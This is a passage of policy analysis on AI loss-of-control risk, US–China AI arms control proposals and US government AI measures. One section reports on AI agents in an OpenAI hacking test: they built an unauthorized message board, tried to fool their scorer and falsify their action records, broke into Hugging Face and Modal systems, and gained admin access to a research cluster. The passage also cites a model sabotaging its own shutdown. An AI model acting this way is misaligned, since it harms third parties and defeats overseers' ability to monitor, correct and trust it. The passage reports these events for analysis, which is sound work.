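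Other legislators have addressed the companies more directly. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), policymakers also attended a forum in the Capitol in September 2025 on warning signs and on precautions that would make sense under almost any forecast. The federation organized it with the Future of Life Institute, which was about to call for a ban on superintelligence. By early 2026 loss of control was an established subject in Washington, but there is little agreement on what works. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026)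 consulted 24 American experts because it was still uncertain how effective the available legal and policy measures were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face published a technical account in late July, and OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published one on August 26.

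The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI had reduced some of the safeguards it uses in public products to find out what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype not intended for release.

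Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on July 8 one of them set up an unauthorized message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

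The agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer or alter the records of their own actions. This effort led to the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

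OpenAI says that a primary cause was agents trying to look up solutions, while METR, an outside investigator, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, they were trying to cheat on a test, which doesn't require hostility to people or a wish to escape.

The intrusion was still serious. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

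#### What people noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity disables an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents create a new message board |
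| July 11 | Agents begin the large-scale attack on Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Hugging Face announced the attack three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. These events closely fit RAND's warning a year earlier about detection and escalation.

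Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on whose definition one uses.

| Source | What counts as loss of control | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | The AI escapes all human efforts to contain its impact | No, because OpenAI could stop the runs |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Partly, because oversight failed but the damage was limited |
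| Gruetzemacher | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Probably not, because OpenAI began stopping the runs the day its alarm went off |

The incident is strong evidence that current AI can get past a leading developer's barriers and act for more than a week before the developer notices, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop an AI that was trying to stay running.

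The investigation also had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to analyze most of its roughly 1,300 transcripts with AI tools that it calls often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says the cuts did not affect its main conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it was aware, while writing, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

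### An ordinary security failure?

Skeptics can explain much of what happened without a new category of threat. OpenAI asked its models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, connected them all to a service not designed to keep its users apart, and then overlooked the warnings. Any company that ran powerful hacking software this way could expect trouble, and the remedy would be better isolation and better communication between teams.

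Hugging Face's account gives this reading some support. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and acted somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do. Fortune concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking.

The transcripts published four weeks later make that conclusion hard to sustain, because they show some agents considering whether they had permission, which conventional software with a security hole does not do. One agent, in reasoning quoted by OpenAI, described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its task, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had not been asked to attack them. A third posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

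The events of early July are even stronger evidence. OpenAI closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, wiping the old message board. The agents had a new one the day the rebuild finished. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run for the model. Training had apparently rewarded some of this behavior. If so, closing one route does not remove the tendency to look for others.

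OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A company in its position has mixed motives for saying so, because flawed training is harder to fix than a badly configured server but sounds less like negligence. The evidence supports both explanations, with poor security better explaining how far the agents got and misalignment better explaining why they kept going.

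Skeptics have a stronger case when they question how far the incident generalizes. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6 percent of the total. But more than half of those 1,200 later joined the attack, so an operator who looked at agents one at a time could underestimate what they would do together.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator gave a personal view that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. That prediction matters for national security because nobody can quarantine a downloaded open model the way OpenAI quarantined its prototype.

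### Slow down, or lead

People who accept that loss of control is a real danger still disagree about racing. The danger is one reason Katzke and Futerman argue for mutual restraint. It is also part of the case for the superintelligence ban that Mike Mullen and Susan Rice endorsed and for the cap on training that Gladstone proposed.

The Harris brothers and Mark Beall, who wrote Gladstone's plan, all later accepted some competition. By 2025 the brothers were describing a secure national superintelligence project, and Beall wanted to accelerate AI development in the United States. They still feared losing control of AI, but the fear that China would go ahead regardless influenced their proposals more.

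CNAS has consistently argued that the United States should keep its lead and prepare for accidents. CNAS (2025) wrote that the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation does not remove the need to assess risks, including loss of control. In *Off Target*, CNAS presented alignment as a source of military strength, because the advantage will go to whoever can field reliable systems. This is probably the safety argument most likely to persuade a hawk. Its weakness is that reliability is harder to see than speed. CNAS itself says outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer is doing enough, so an official under pressure may buy the model that is ready first.

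Others see restraint as the danger. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. The essay appeared on July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so it could not have taken the incident into account. AI amplifies a state's power only as long as the state can direct it, and the incident is some reason to doubt that states will always be able to.

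Jacob Stokes of CNAS counts large-scale misalignment or loss of control among the ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. If the American military relied on one family of models for planning, intelligence and cyber defense, and that family proved untrustworthy, commanders might have to stop using all of those models at once. China could then gain an advantage without having built anything better. The United States could gain in the same way if a Chinese system failed. A hawk who cares only about relative power therefore has a reason to want the American military to adopt AI more carefully than China does, even if that means adopting it more slowly.

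An escaped system that spread across borders would be different, since it could harm both countries. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but the break-in did not prompt their talks. According to CNAS, the two presidents had already discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

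## Kissinger and Allison's proposal for AI arms control

The best-known American proposal for limiting AI jointly with China came from Henry Kissinger, who negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and Graham Allison, who wrote a classic study of the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to start talking about how to prevent the most dangerous advances in AI. The essay appeared in Foreign Affairs in October, the month before Kissinger died. They did not ask either country to stop competing, so someone who favors racing could accept much of their proposal.

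### What the nuclear rivals had in common

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow both wanted nuclear superiority, but they also shared some dangers. Both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each would have been in danger if terrorists had obtained a weapon from the other's arsenal, so they told each other how they guarded against this. And once each could destroy the other even after being attacked, both had reason to avoid confrontations that could lead to war.

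Some of the resulting limits were informal, such as an understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's surveillance. Others were set by treaty, including a 1972 limit on missile defenses and a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. Kissinger and Allison conclude that rivals can restrain themselves without trusting each other or giving up their vital interests.

Nuclear restraints came slowly. The superpowers banned atmospheric tests 14 years after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, agreed on a nonproliferation treaty after 19 years and first limited their missile launchers after 23. Kissinger and Allison report that some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years, and the two men wanted restraints on AI in place before then.

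### Why they reject a pause

In 2023 Elon Musk wanted a six-month pause in AI development, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison think all three ideas repeat nuclear proposals that failed because they required leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. In 1946 President Truman sent Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan to transfer American nuclear weapons to an international authority and forbid every country from building its own. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and had a bomb three years later.

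Kissinger and Allison argue that no great power has ever declined to develop a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to protect them.

This claim covers only whether great powers forgo developing a technology. They have given up or limited weapons they already had, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. The historical record is therefore stronger evidence against asking a country not to build AGI than against limiting what it does with AGI afterward. This does little to reassure people who fear losing control of AI, because they think the danger begins when someone builds it.

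Kissinger and Allison would eventually create an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. The global body they reject is closer to Baruch's authority, which would have owned all the world's nuclear weapons. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA might leave the United States and China almost as free as before.

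### Three differences and four proposals

Kissinger and Allison warn against copying nuclear arms control because AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. Private companies lead its development, and they are likely to give national interests too little weight as they compete. AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it the way they counted missiles. It is also advancing too fast for negotiations that take decades.

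They propose:

- a US commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence, which would recommend mandatory safeguards such as testing new models for extreme risks before release
- a private conversation in which Biden and Xi would discuss how each judged the risks, what his country was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers
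- an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others, which neither government would formally endorse
- later, formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI to set up an international framework and the agency

The commission is a response to the power of private companies, and the leaders could have talked within weeks, which helps with the problem of speed. But the plan has no real answer to the difficulty of counting AI, and Kissinger and Allison never name a weapon, an ability or an amount of computing power that the two countries should limit. They could reply that the talks were meant to settle this, but the omission leaves their proposal closer to a plan for talks than one for arms control.

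### The "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues why checking compliance is so hard. A country will accept inspections only if they reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing its other secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's army. To find out whether a large AI model has military uses, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how people use it. That access could expose weaknesses across the country's armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for such models.

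AI could also make other weapons harder to recognize. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship. An army could quickly retrain a fleet of farm drones for reconnaissance or attack.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI recognizable instead of trying to limit AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s both had put their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets stayed above ground. The silos were meant to protect the missiles rather than help inspectors, but they made the two easy to tell apart. Governments could similarly require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or reason in a way that auditors can follow.

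A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these rules. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could enforce them alone, since DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls. They also think a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many important players, whereas Kissinger and Allison saw only two AI superpowers. Members would share military AI only with countries that adopted the cartel's standards. Companies would join to win government business, keep access to markets and get help with the cost of compliance.

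The cartel could make honest countries' weapons easier to understand, making a misreading in a crisis less likely. But a government that wanted to cheat would leave out the watermark. Auditors could check declared military systems, but finding undeclared ones would require searching civilian systems, which Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse. The plan would also do little to slow a race to AGI, because Vaynman and Volpe expect the same AGI to serve both civilian and military purposes. They worry less about the race than many hawks do, since they expect any lead to be too short for the winner to remake the international order.

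### When limits have worked

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre used the history of weapons agreements to ask when limits on military AI might succeed. They think countries weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness," which includes cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but countries have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because those are less useful.

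Even an agreement that countries want has to be feasible. Lamberth and Scharre name four conditions: the limit is clear, countries can comply with it, they can verify that others comply, and few countries have to agree. Before the First World War, a treaty banned poison gas only when armies fired it in projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the treaty's wording did not prohibit. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and both countries stopped holding back from bombing cities. An AI that acted against its operators' intentions could wreck an agreement in the same way, even if both governments meant to keep it.

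Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways to verify limits on AI:

- **Inspecting software.** This is weak because a country can install a forbidden update once the inspectors leave.
- **Limiting what outsiders can see.** For example, countries could ban all small armed drones instead of trying to tell smart ones from simple ones.
- **Setting rules for behavior.** Navies could agree on how crewless ships should act near other vessels, whatever software they run.
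- **Controlling chips and large computing clusters.** Even a leaky system could work, because a cheater would need a great many chips to train an advanced model.

Controls on computing are the most relevant to AGI, but they work mainly before a model is trained, because a finished model can run on far less hardware. As with Gladstone's proposed cap, regulators would also have to keep tightening the limit as algorithms improved. For one image-recognition test, the computing required halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, regulators would have to lower a cap by 94 percent in three years to keep a given ability out of reach.

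The table applies several of these conditions to four possible agreements. The judgments in it are illustrative and are not Lamberth and Scharre's.

| Possible agreement | Military value given up | How clear is it? | Can rivals verify it? | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Low | Fairly clear | Hardly at all | Two to begin with |
| Governments warn each other of AI incidents | Very low | Unclear until they define an incident | Sometimes, if the damage crosses a border | Two |
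| No small armed drones | High | Clear | Partly, because drones are visible | Many |
| A cap on computing power for training | Very high, if AGI would be decisive | Clear, if it is a number | Partly, through chips and data centers | Those able to train the largest models |

The agreements that require countries to give up the least are the easiest to reach, but they would do little to slow a race. A cap on computing power should seem especially hard to negotiate to a hawk who thinks AGI would be decisive, and less so to someone who thinks it would be useful but not decisive.

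Lamberth and Scharre also want the United States to hold back Chinese chipmaking and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so that it can control their access to computing power. This could limit China's AI without China's consent, but it would probably make an agreement harder to reach, since China has little reason to accept a system of control that its rival runs.

Lamberth and Scharre recommend starting small, for instance with an agreement on autonomous ships modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on weapons, and Lamberth and Scharre take this as a sign that even modest results require much patience. If AGI were only a few years away, there would be little time for such a slow process.

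### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg argued in July 2026 that AI arms control would help China at America's expense. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They reject the kind of agreement Kissinger and Allison hoped for, though they do not discuss the pair's essay.

Dodge and Hochberg think China favors arms control because it expects to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They also say China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so anything that slows everyone else helps it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

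They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or plan an email scam without any change that an inspector could see. They are wary of an international agency too. Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, which led to the IAEA, countries received nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programs.

According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains much of the argument about verification, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. This is a reason to check the section's facts with extra care, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

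The argument about cheating is strongest against a treaty that slows both countries down. It is weak against Kissinger and Allison's first steps, because a panel of scientists and a conversation between presidents create no limits for China to break. The claim that China is eager for arms control is also doubtful. Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's 2025 plan for global AI governance and its proposal for a new international organization, but Beijing may like international bodies it can shape and still be reluctant to make commitments to Washington.

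Their alternative is for the United States to move as fast as possible while denying China chips, cloud computing, software and talent. This is hard to reconcile with their view that computing power is not suited to inspections or ceilings, since a government that can track advanced chips well enough to deny them could also count many of them. They cite leaks in current controls as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, but such leaks also weaken a policy of denial. In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. In another, at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

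Dodge and Hochberg also take seriously the danger that AI will resist control. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that stopping the spread of such systems is extremely important, but keeping them from China would not help Americans control their own systems.

### Sullivan's case for talks

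Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, takes a position close to Kissinger and Allison's. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the United States and China need to talk because they are competing so hard. He worked to keep the United States ahead in AI while in office and expects the race to intensify. But he thinks both countries face danger from terrorists with AI-designed weapons, from military systems that start a conflict by accident, and perhaps one day from a powerful AI with aims of its own.

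Sullivan agrees that AI is hard to count and that private companies lead its development. He adds that the same model can be useful and lethal, that the dangers do not come only from states, and that experts disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will advance. PBS reports that he and Tal Feldman, a former colleague, have written an essay setting out eight scenarios for competition with China. Sullivan values unofficial talks among scholars and business leaders but thinks they cannot replace direct talks between governments.

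In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan, who helped negotiate the statement, writes in his essay that it took more than a year. Chinese officials were skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. His account is evidence against Dodge and Hochberg's portrayal of China as eager, though he has an interest in presenting the statement as an achievement.

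It also illustrates Kissinger and Allison's worry about speed. If two governments need a year to agree on a point almost nobody disputes, they may need far longer to agree on a limit that requires them to give something up. The promise is also hard to check. Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command.

### The talks so far

| Date | Meeting | Result |
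|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Officials and experts, Geneva | Discussion of risks, but no agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Plan for an intergovernmental dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
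| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Unwritten understanding on military AI |

The presidential meeting that Kissinger and Allison called for took place within weeks, but later progress was much slower. At the Geneva meeting, China used part of the session to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese radio account published in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, though both sides identified risks that needed more work.

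Little more cooperation followed the nuclear statement until May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two countries would set up a "protocol," particularly to keep AI models away from "non-state actors." This goal closely resembles the interest in nonproliferation that Kissinger and Allison found in the Cold War. It is harder to pursue with AI because Chinese companies have published powerful models that anyone can download.

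Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. He may well be right, but the discussion would then exclude the hardware that Lamberth and Scharre consider most controllable.

#### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during economic and trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. China's Foreign Ministry said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και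 Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

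Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A government can't warn a rival about something its own companies haven't noticed, so the United States would have had little to share through an incident channel until OpenAI made the connection.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country has much reason to accept limits. He still sees talks as a way for both governments to understand the risks.

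Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favors "AI safety in parallel," which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. If each country made its own systems safer without waiting for the other, verification would matter less. This would not stop either country from racing, but it could make an accident less likely in both.

#### The understanding in Shenzhen

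The two countries were still setting up the channel in early November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

Bessent's account of that meeting shows why Lamberth and Scharre stress clarity. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version could require human involvement when a drone chooses a target or a missile defense system fires at an incoming warhead, while the second could leave both decisions to machines. "Involved" might also mean anything from making the decision to monitoring the system.

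The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control, but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, which gives it a reason to keep humans out of those decisions.

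Neither government treated the understanding as a reason to compete less. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their technological lead, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the international agency Kissinger and Allison wanted.

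Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, they could at least specify whether it covers every military decision or only major ones.

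## What the United States government decided, 2023–2026

The United States government has not adopted the USCC's proposal for a crash program to build AGI. It has instead competed with China by helping American companies build data centers, restricting China's access to chips and pushing the US armed forces to use AI sooner. When AI executives suggested slowing down in September 2026, President Trump kept backing rapid development and signed a voluntary safety accord with six of them.

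The main measures differ in legal force. Only one, a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, requires officials to plan for AGI.

| Measure | Legal force | Place of AGI | What racing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 24, 2024 | Directs federal agencies | Deals with frontier models | Leading in safe AI and using it in government |
| AI Action Plan, July 23, 2025 | None by itself | None of its three pillars is a program to build AGI | Having the dominant AI industry |
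| Section 1535 of the defense act, December 18, 2025 | Law, binding on the Defense Department | Named as something to plan for | Watching rivals' progress |
| Department of War AI strategy, January 9, 2026 | Directs the military | None of its four aims is to build AGI | Adopting AI faster |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Covers frontier models | Sets no pace |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4, 2026 | Coordinates federal agencies | "Super Intelligence" covers all AI | Keeping America in the lead |

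### From safe leadership to dominance

The Biden administration issued the first national security memorandum on AI. It ran to nearly 40 pages and met a requirement in Biden's 2023 AI executive order, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The administration hoped to preserve any advantage over China by getting more federal agencies to use AI, according to The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge*. It also wanted to lead the world in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and to build international agreement on how to govern the technology.

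Biden's officials treated safety as part of leading in AI. In the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, reproduced by AGORA, they told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. That last ability is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues later called an intelligence recursion. But companies could refuse the tests without breaking any rule.

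The USCC published its proposal less than four weeks after the memorandum, and asked Congress to go much further than the administration had chosen to. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later, in his order on American AI dominance, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

The Trump administration's main policy statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, the United States wins if the world uses its chips, models and cloud services, and no single invention would settle the contest.

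America's AI Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Its goals include removing regulations that slow AI development and issuing data center permits faster. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery calls the goals nonbinding in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. The day the White House released the plan, Trump also signed three executive orders that bind federal agencies, covering permits, AI exports and political bias in models the government buys.

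The plan also addresses some of the dangers. It calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It asks the Pentagon to arrange priority access to companies' computing power, but only for use in a national emergency. This is a much milder version of the DX rating that the USCC wanted, which would have given priority in peacetime.

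An official can support all of this without expecting AGI soon. When the plan came out, David Sacks said that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). His reason would hold even if AGI were decades away, because today's AI already affects economic growth and military strength. It also fits his support for selling chips to the Gulf states. Someone who thinks this way would have little use for a crash program, because it would take chips from the companies whose exports he wants to increase.

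### The Pentagon's hurry to adopt AI

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued three memoranda that turned the dominance policy into orders for the armed forces. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as an agenda for AI, data and innovation at "wartime speed." The most important memorandum (Department of War, 2026), signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quotes Trump's order on dominance and applies it to "Military AI Dominance."

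According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the department's strategy has four aims: to encourage experiments with AI models, remove bureaucratic obstacles, invest where the United States has an edge (such as computing and model development), and carry out seven high-priority projects. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release.

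The 30-day target responds to slow procurement, a weakness Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre had warned about. The military would gain more from a good model this month than from a slightly better one next year.

But the target leaves little time to fix problems found in testing. The department could probably finish outside tests like those Miles Brundage describes within the month. If they showed that a model had learned the wrong goal, the developer might need far longer to correct it. Officials would then have to miss the deadline or accept the risk. Hegseth's strategy, which tolerates "imperfect alignment," leans toward accepting the risk.

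The strategy is an order from the secretary, so it binds the military's commands and agencies. It affects AI companies only through the contracts they sign, and a later secretary could withdraw it.

### What Congress wrote about AGI

Congress explicitly addressed AGI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill that would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). In December, House and Senate negotiators added a similar body to the defense bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). They called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI in its mandate.

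The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee consists of senior defense officials. Lawfare reports that they must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. They must also write policies for adopting and governing advanced systems, including those only approaching AGI, and for reducing their risks, according to ETO, a research group that tracks AI legislation. The law requires the committee to be created by April 1, 2026, to meet every quarter, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

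These duties are closer to the contingency planning that Mitre asked the Senate for in March 2025 than to the crash program the USCC proposed. Congress asked the Pentagon to find out how far China and others had progressed, and it left open whether the United States should race.

The schedule is slow, given that the American lead is measured in months. A committee that began on the last permitted day and met once a quarter would hold three or four meetings before its report was due. Its first assessment of rivals could be out of date by the time Congress read it.

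The act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and many of them concern faster adoption, according to an analysis by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold for the Institute for Law and AI. The AI subtitle is part of a title on cyberspace, alongside rules for cyber operations and information technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

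Two security provisions address the fear that China will steal the AI that American companies build. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, and another provision puts security requirements into Pentagon contracts. The contract requirements have more force because companies must meet them to win the Pentagon's business, but a lab that sells nothing to the military could ignore both the requirements and the guidance.

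### A race without a crash program

Most of the funding for the American race to AGI is private. The government has helped AI companies with permits, lighter regulation and export policy, but it has not chosen their goals or told them how to reach AGI.

The administration's 2027 budget request comes closest to changing this. It includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money. The request is therefore large enough to pay for a crash program, though it equals about 7 percent of the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

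The budget request resembles a crash program in size, but unlike the Manhattan Project, it has no single goal or command. The military could use government-owned computers to run planning tools, analyze satellite images or train its own models. The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort begun in November 2025, uses the rhetoric of the Manhattan Project but applies AI to scientific research. If officials decided to build AGI themselves, owning the hardware would make it easier to start.

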